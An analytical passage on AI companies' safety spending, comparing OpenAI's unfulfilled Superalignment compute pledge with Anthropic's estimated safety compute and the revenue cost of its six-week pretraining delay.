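Most research on unreleased models will still be done by the companies that own them, so how much gets done depends heavily on their spending. OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received close to that amount.

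The team got a much smaller allocation in OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. They routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that the group had sometimes struggled for compute. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, but one said it had been there from the beginning.

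A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. This second-hand summary doesn't specify which year's compute the percentage refers to.

That omission matters because the pledge was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it at the end. The pledge also covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI's total computing tripled every year, and the team received a fifth of the 2023 amount each year. Its share of the current total would fall from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth. If the team instead received 5% of the 2023 amount each year, its share would fall from 5% to below 0.2%. OpenAI could therefore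 have kept its promise while giving the team less than 1% of its computing by 2026.

OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general rather than to one team. Under that reading, the company could count safety work done anywhere within it. Since ordinary post-training improves both safety and capability, OpenAI might be able to justify almost any percentage.

Anthropic's estimate that safety used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026 has the same weakness, but it still indicates the scale of spending. Based on Anthropic's spending in the first half of the year and in the third quarter, that week's safety compute would have cost between $10 million and $30 million. The Alignment Project, a large international fund, awarded about $36 million to 60 projects in its first round. One company may therefore spend as much on safety compute in a month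 as the fund awarded in that round.

These percentages can't be used to rank the two companies, because OpenAI's figure covers one team in 2023 and 2024, while Anthropic's isn't limited to one team. A comparison would need yearly accounts of safety spending under a shared definition, which no laboratory publishes.

Some of the largest safety costs would be missing from such accounts anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that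 no incident had prompted the decision. Fortune had reported in August that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

Delaying a model's release barely shows up in a budget. Anthropic has already committed to paying for its chips and can use them for smaller experiments or customers in the meantime, so its compute bill could be the same with or without the delay. Researchers who move from capabilities to safety also stay on the same payroll. The company mostly loses the revenue and influence it would have gained by releasing the model sooner.

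A rough calculation shows how large that cost might be. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the quarter before. If revenue kept growing at that rate but all the growth came six weeks late, revenue would be about 16% lower at any given time, or $2.6 billion lower in a quarter of that size. That estimate is probably far too high, because growth also comes from existing models and new data centres. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If revenue growth also came two to three days late, the loss would be about $170 million a quarter.

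Even the lower figure is more than four times the value of the Alignment Project's first round. But a smaller loss also means less time gained, and Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, with international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He gives no total, which would be hard to calculate because nobody can observe what the company would have earned otherwise.
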